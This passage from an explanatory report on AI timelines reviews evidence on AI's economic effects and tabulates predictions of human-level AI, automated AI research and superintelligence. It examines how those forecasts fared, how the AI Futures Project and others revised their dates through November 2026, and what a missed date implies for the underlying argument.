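This is the best direct evidence for weak links, though it has limits. Developers chose whether to adopt the tools, so even careful matching cannot remove every difference between the groups. The data leave out most software that companies write for their own use. The elasticity describes tools that still needed human review, and it could rise quickly if people came to trust AI to check and release its own work.

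### Jobs and output

The effect on jobs and output is even harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 business executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three. If both forecasts are right, companies will need slightly less labour than they would without AI.

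The survey is good evidence that AI had not already transformed most companies. It is weak evidence about the next few years, because most of the period it covers came before models could complete long tasks, and managers may not notice what their staff do with AI. An average across companies can also hide large losses in a few occupations.

Economists' forecasts of AI's effect on productivity over the next decade range widely, even without an intelligence explosion. Jones and Tonetti cite one estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth and another of 0.7 points. Over ten years, these would make the economy about 1 or 7 per cent more productive, neither of which would be a singularity. Output figures also leave out some of what people gain. When researchers asked people in experiments how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots, the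 answers implied benefits well above the providers' revenue.

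## How have the predicted dates fared?

Human-level or superhuman AI has not arrived by any of the predicted dates that have passed. Since early 2025, however, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve. In November 2026 several of them moved their dates much earlier, and some now expect AI to take over AI research in 2027.

### Four different events

Predictions are hard to compare because people put dates on different events:

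- *Human-level AI* matches or beats people at their work. In 2023 AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, asked 2,778 of them when machines would outperform people at every task.
- *Automated AI research* is the second step of the argument. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, place it at the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human ones without AI.
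- *Superintelligence* surpasses even the best experts.
- The *singularity* is the upheaval that may follow.

Forecasters also use AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, to mean different things. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it means AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every desk job, for at most five times the cost. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, uses it in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to mean something close to superintelligence.

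| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | superintelligence | by 2000, "more probable than not" | missed |
| Vinge | 1993 | superhuman intelligence, with the singularity soon after | by 2023; surprised if before 2005 or after 2030 | 2023 missed, window open |
| Kurzweil | by 2005 | human-level AI | 2029 | open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | singularity | 2045 | open |
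| AI Impacts survey | 2022 | human-level AI | even chance by 2060 | open |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | human-level AI | even chance by 2047 | open |
| *AI 2027* | 2025 | automated AI research, then superintelligence | 2027, as the most likely year | open |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | spring 2026 | AGI | 2050, if it comes before 2100 | open |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | automated AI research | probably 2027 | open |
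| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | superintelligence | 35–65% chance before 2028 | open |
| Patel | November 2026 | superintelligence | by 2030 | open |

Survey dates depend heavily on the wording. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), researchers' median was 2047 for machines that beat people at every task and 2116 for machines that could do every job, although the first kind of machine could presumably do every job too. Each respondent also gave only three pairs of a year and a probability, so analysts have to make several judgement calls to fit a curve to each respondent's answers and combine the curves, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. A median also doesn't show how likely earlier dates are. The 2023 survey that gave an even chance by 2047 gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027.

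The panel's median year of 2050 assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert put the chance of that at 80 per cent, so together the two answers imply only about a 40 per cent chance of such agreement by 2050.

### A list of failures

Others shared Good's early optimism. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, said in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected humanlike computers by around 2010. All these predictions appear in The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website.

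The archive includes only predictions that failed or are still open, so it can't show how often forecasters are right. Also, until human-level AI exists, a forecast of its date can fail only by being too early, so any such list would look equally bad whether human-level AI was a year or a century away.

Forecasts of smaller milestones are a fairer test, because AI has already reached many of them. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked AI researchers' survey answers about achievements such as winning the World Series of Poker. The researchers had predicted six milestones too early and six too late, and their errors were small.

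### Recent forecasts have been too slow

That balance has since disappeared. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

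| Forecast | Forecaster | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 | median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | solved one in September 2026 |
| AI scores 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | Todd, 2025 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| AI scores 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd, 2025 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
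| OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The mathematics forecast was wrong by about 28 years, and even optimists allowed too much time. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most confident quarter of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040, while the least confident quarter gave 30 per cent. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, did predict the breakthrough in July 2025, but the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

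Another forecast was nearly met before the survey closed. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a task AI could complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, METR reported that Mythos Preview had reached 3.1 hours.

Todd blames his own errors largely on uncertainty about whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. If other forecasters did the same, many of these misses are one mistake repeated on several benchmarks. The misses are good evidence that people were slow to believe the new trend, but they don't show that the next round of forecasts will also be too slow. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on economy-wide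 output or employment by now.

AI company leaders, the main exception, tended to be too optimistic. Todd found that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard, is harsher. Only one of the five predictions it had settled by September came true. The failures include Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and one by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would write 90 per cent of code that year. The scorecard deliberately picks the loudest predictions, which are probably bolder than most. Amodei's was closer than Musk's, at least at his own company, where Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of new code by May 2026.

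### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have published their past estimates of when AGI would arrive. The table gives the year by which each thought there was an even chance of AGI, which they define demandingly.

| Date of estimate | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 (a rough reconstruction) | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
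| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's predicted dates both moved earlier for years and then later. Kokotajlo moved his later in early 2025, mainly because Lifland and a colleague convinced him that high benchmark scores would still leave gaps to fill. Lifland moved his later that summer, after correcting errors in the group's model and seeing evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down. He moved it later again after a new model gave a later date.

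Newspapers exaggerated this change by comparing the old *most likely year* with a new *median*. Suppose someone gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance, 2028 a 17 per cent chance and 2029 a 13 per cent chance, and spreads the remaining 50 per cent thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029. The AI Futures Project had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027.

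In February 2026, however, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as they had predicted in the scenario. At that pace, the scenario's progression from automated coding to superintelligence would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. In July, with more data, they raised the figure to about 75 per cent.

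By then their predicted dates were already getting earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an *automated coder* from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an easier milestone than automated research, since it requires only that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI ones.

The group had been estimating that date from METR's time horizons, but nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. They subtract one from the speed-up, work out how quickly the remainder doubles and extend the trend. For example, if programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI and the extra 0.5 doubles twice in a year, they will work three times as fast by the end of that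 year. The August update moved their dates only slightly closer.

### November 2026

The large change came after METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI had sped up progress there by a factor of about 1.7, five months earlier than *AI 2027* had predicted. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4 per cent.

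Kokotajlo had previously given an even chance of automated AI research before 2029. He and his co-authors now all think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slow AI development. They used several methods to estimate the date.

| Method | Date of automated AI research |
|---|---|
| extend recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
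| extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| extend the growing share of Anthropic's research that AI does | late 2027 |
| extend the growth in how much each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| run their earlier model and keep only the cases that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The third method relies on a steep rise in the share of Anthropic's research and development work led by Claude, which Patel reports went from under 1 per cent in February to more than 26 per cent in August.

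The first method assumes that automation will not speed progress up any further, so a date in 2027 doesn't depend on the third step of the argument, that the feedback sustains itself. But the agreement between the methods is less impressive than it looks, because they draw largely on data from one company and on METR's very uncertain estimate of that company's speed-up.

The last method is the least convincing. A model that gave what happened less than a 4 per cent chance may have the wrong structure, and discarding the cases that don't match doesn't change that structure. The authors looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. They also found that the predicted date is later if the model has to match the much smaller speed-up of 1.2 that they estimated for May.

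Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. Patel also cites METR's report, so his agreement with the AI Futures Project is not fully independent evidence. Mowshowitz changed his view only a little, because he had already taken the AI companies' statements seriously.

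### Do people predict it for their own lifetime?

Some of the best-known dates fall within the forecaster's own lifetime, assuming a long life. Good was 84 at the end of the twentieth century. Vinge, who died in 2024, would have been 86 in 2030, and Kurzweil will be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045. But almost any date within thirty years falls in a middle-aged person's expected lifetime, so this is weak evidence that forecasters are biased toward dates they could live to see.

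If forecasters chose dates they could live to see, older ones would choose nearer dates. The famous predictions don't show this pattern. Good and Simon were both born in 1916, but in 1965 Good gave a date 35 years away and Simon gave one 20 years away. Minsky, at 43, predicted human-level AI within eight years, while Kurzweil, at 57, predicted the singularity in 40. David Chalmers, born in 1966, thought human-level AI was more likely than not by 2100, a date he is unlikely to live to see.

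These are only a few people. Revised forecasts are a better test of whether the dates reflect a wish to live to see the event, because someone's life expectancy hardly changes from year to year. Kokotajlo's median moved from roughly 2070 to 2027 in less than five years, and Lifland's moved from 2060 to 2031 in about four. Such a wish cannot explain changes that large.

The expected wait for advanced AI has shortened, contrary to a similar suspicion that it always stays the same. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* gives the dates when users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected the first truly general AI. Their forecast was 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023, so the expected wait fell from 28 years to 15 and then 10. Superforecasters' estimates have also moved earlier. In a 2022 tournament they gave AGI a 1 per cent chance by 2030 and a 20.5 per cent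 chance by 2050, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. By spring 2026 their median on the Forecasting Research Institute panel was 2047, though the two groups answered different questions.

A forecaster who took full account of the evidence could not predict the direction in which they would next revise their forecast. Several large changes in the same direction, like those on Metaculus, therefore suggest that forecasters react too slowly. Kokotajlo's dates have moved in both directions, so this criticism is harder to apply to him.

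### What does a missed date show?

A forecast can be right that something will happen but wrong about how hard it is. In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39.

A missed date still counts against the argument, and it counts for more if the argument made that date very likely. Let p be the probability that someone gives the argument beforehand, and q the probability that the event would have happened by the date if the argument were right. Once the date has passed without the event, the argument's probability should be

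p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

If p and q are both 50 per cent, the probability that the argument is right falls to 33 per cent. Good's "more probable than not" implies roughly this value of q. With the same p, the probability falls to 9 per cent if q is 90 per cent, but only to 47 per cent if q is 10 per cent.

If 2027 ends without automated AI research, the forecasts that Lifland and colleagues made in November will look much worse. That would do much less to weaken the argument that machine learning will eventually bring a singularity, because that argument doesn't depend on the date. But each missed date should make people less confident that a singularity will come soon, particularly if the next forecast uses the same method.

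A predicted date can also pass because people choose to slow AI down, and such a miss reveals little about the technology. These choices are hard to forecast. In his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots that write notes to themselves and then become agents. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the essay's technical predictions held up but its political and cultural ones mostly did not, and argues that politics now matters more to how AI develops.

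### Can Vinge's window still be met?

Vinge's prediction could still come true, because its window closes at the end of 2030. The dates that Patel, Sentinel and the AI Futures Project give for superintelligence fall within that window. Even at the old rate of progress, models would also reach a time horizon of one working year on METR's checkable tasks before it closes. The Forecasting Research Institute panel is much more doubtful. Its median answers imply only about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, and therefore a lower chance by 2030.

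Vinge's window was for the creation of superhuman intelligence, so he could be right about it even if the singularity itself came after 2030.
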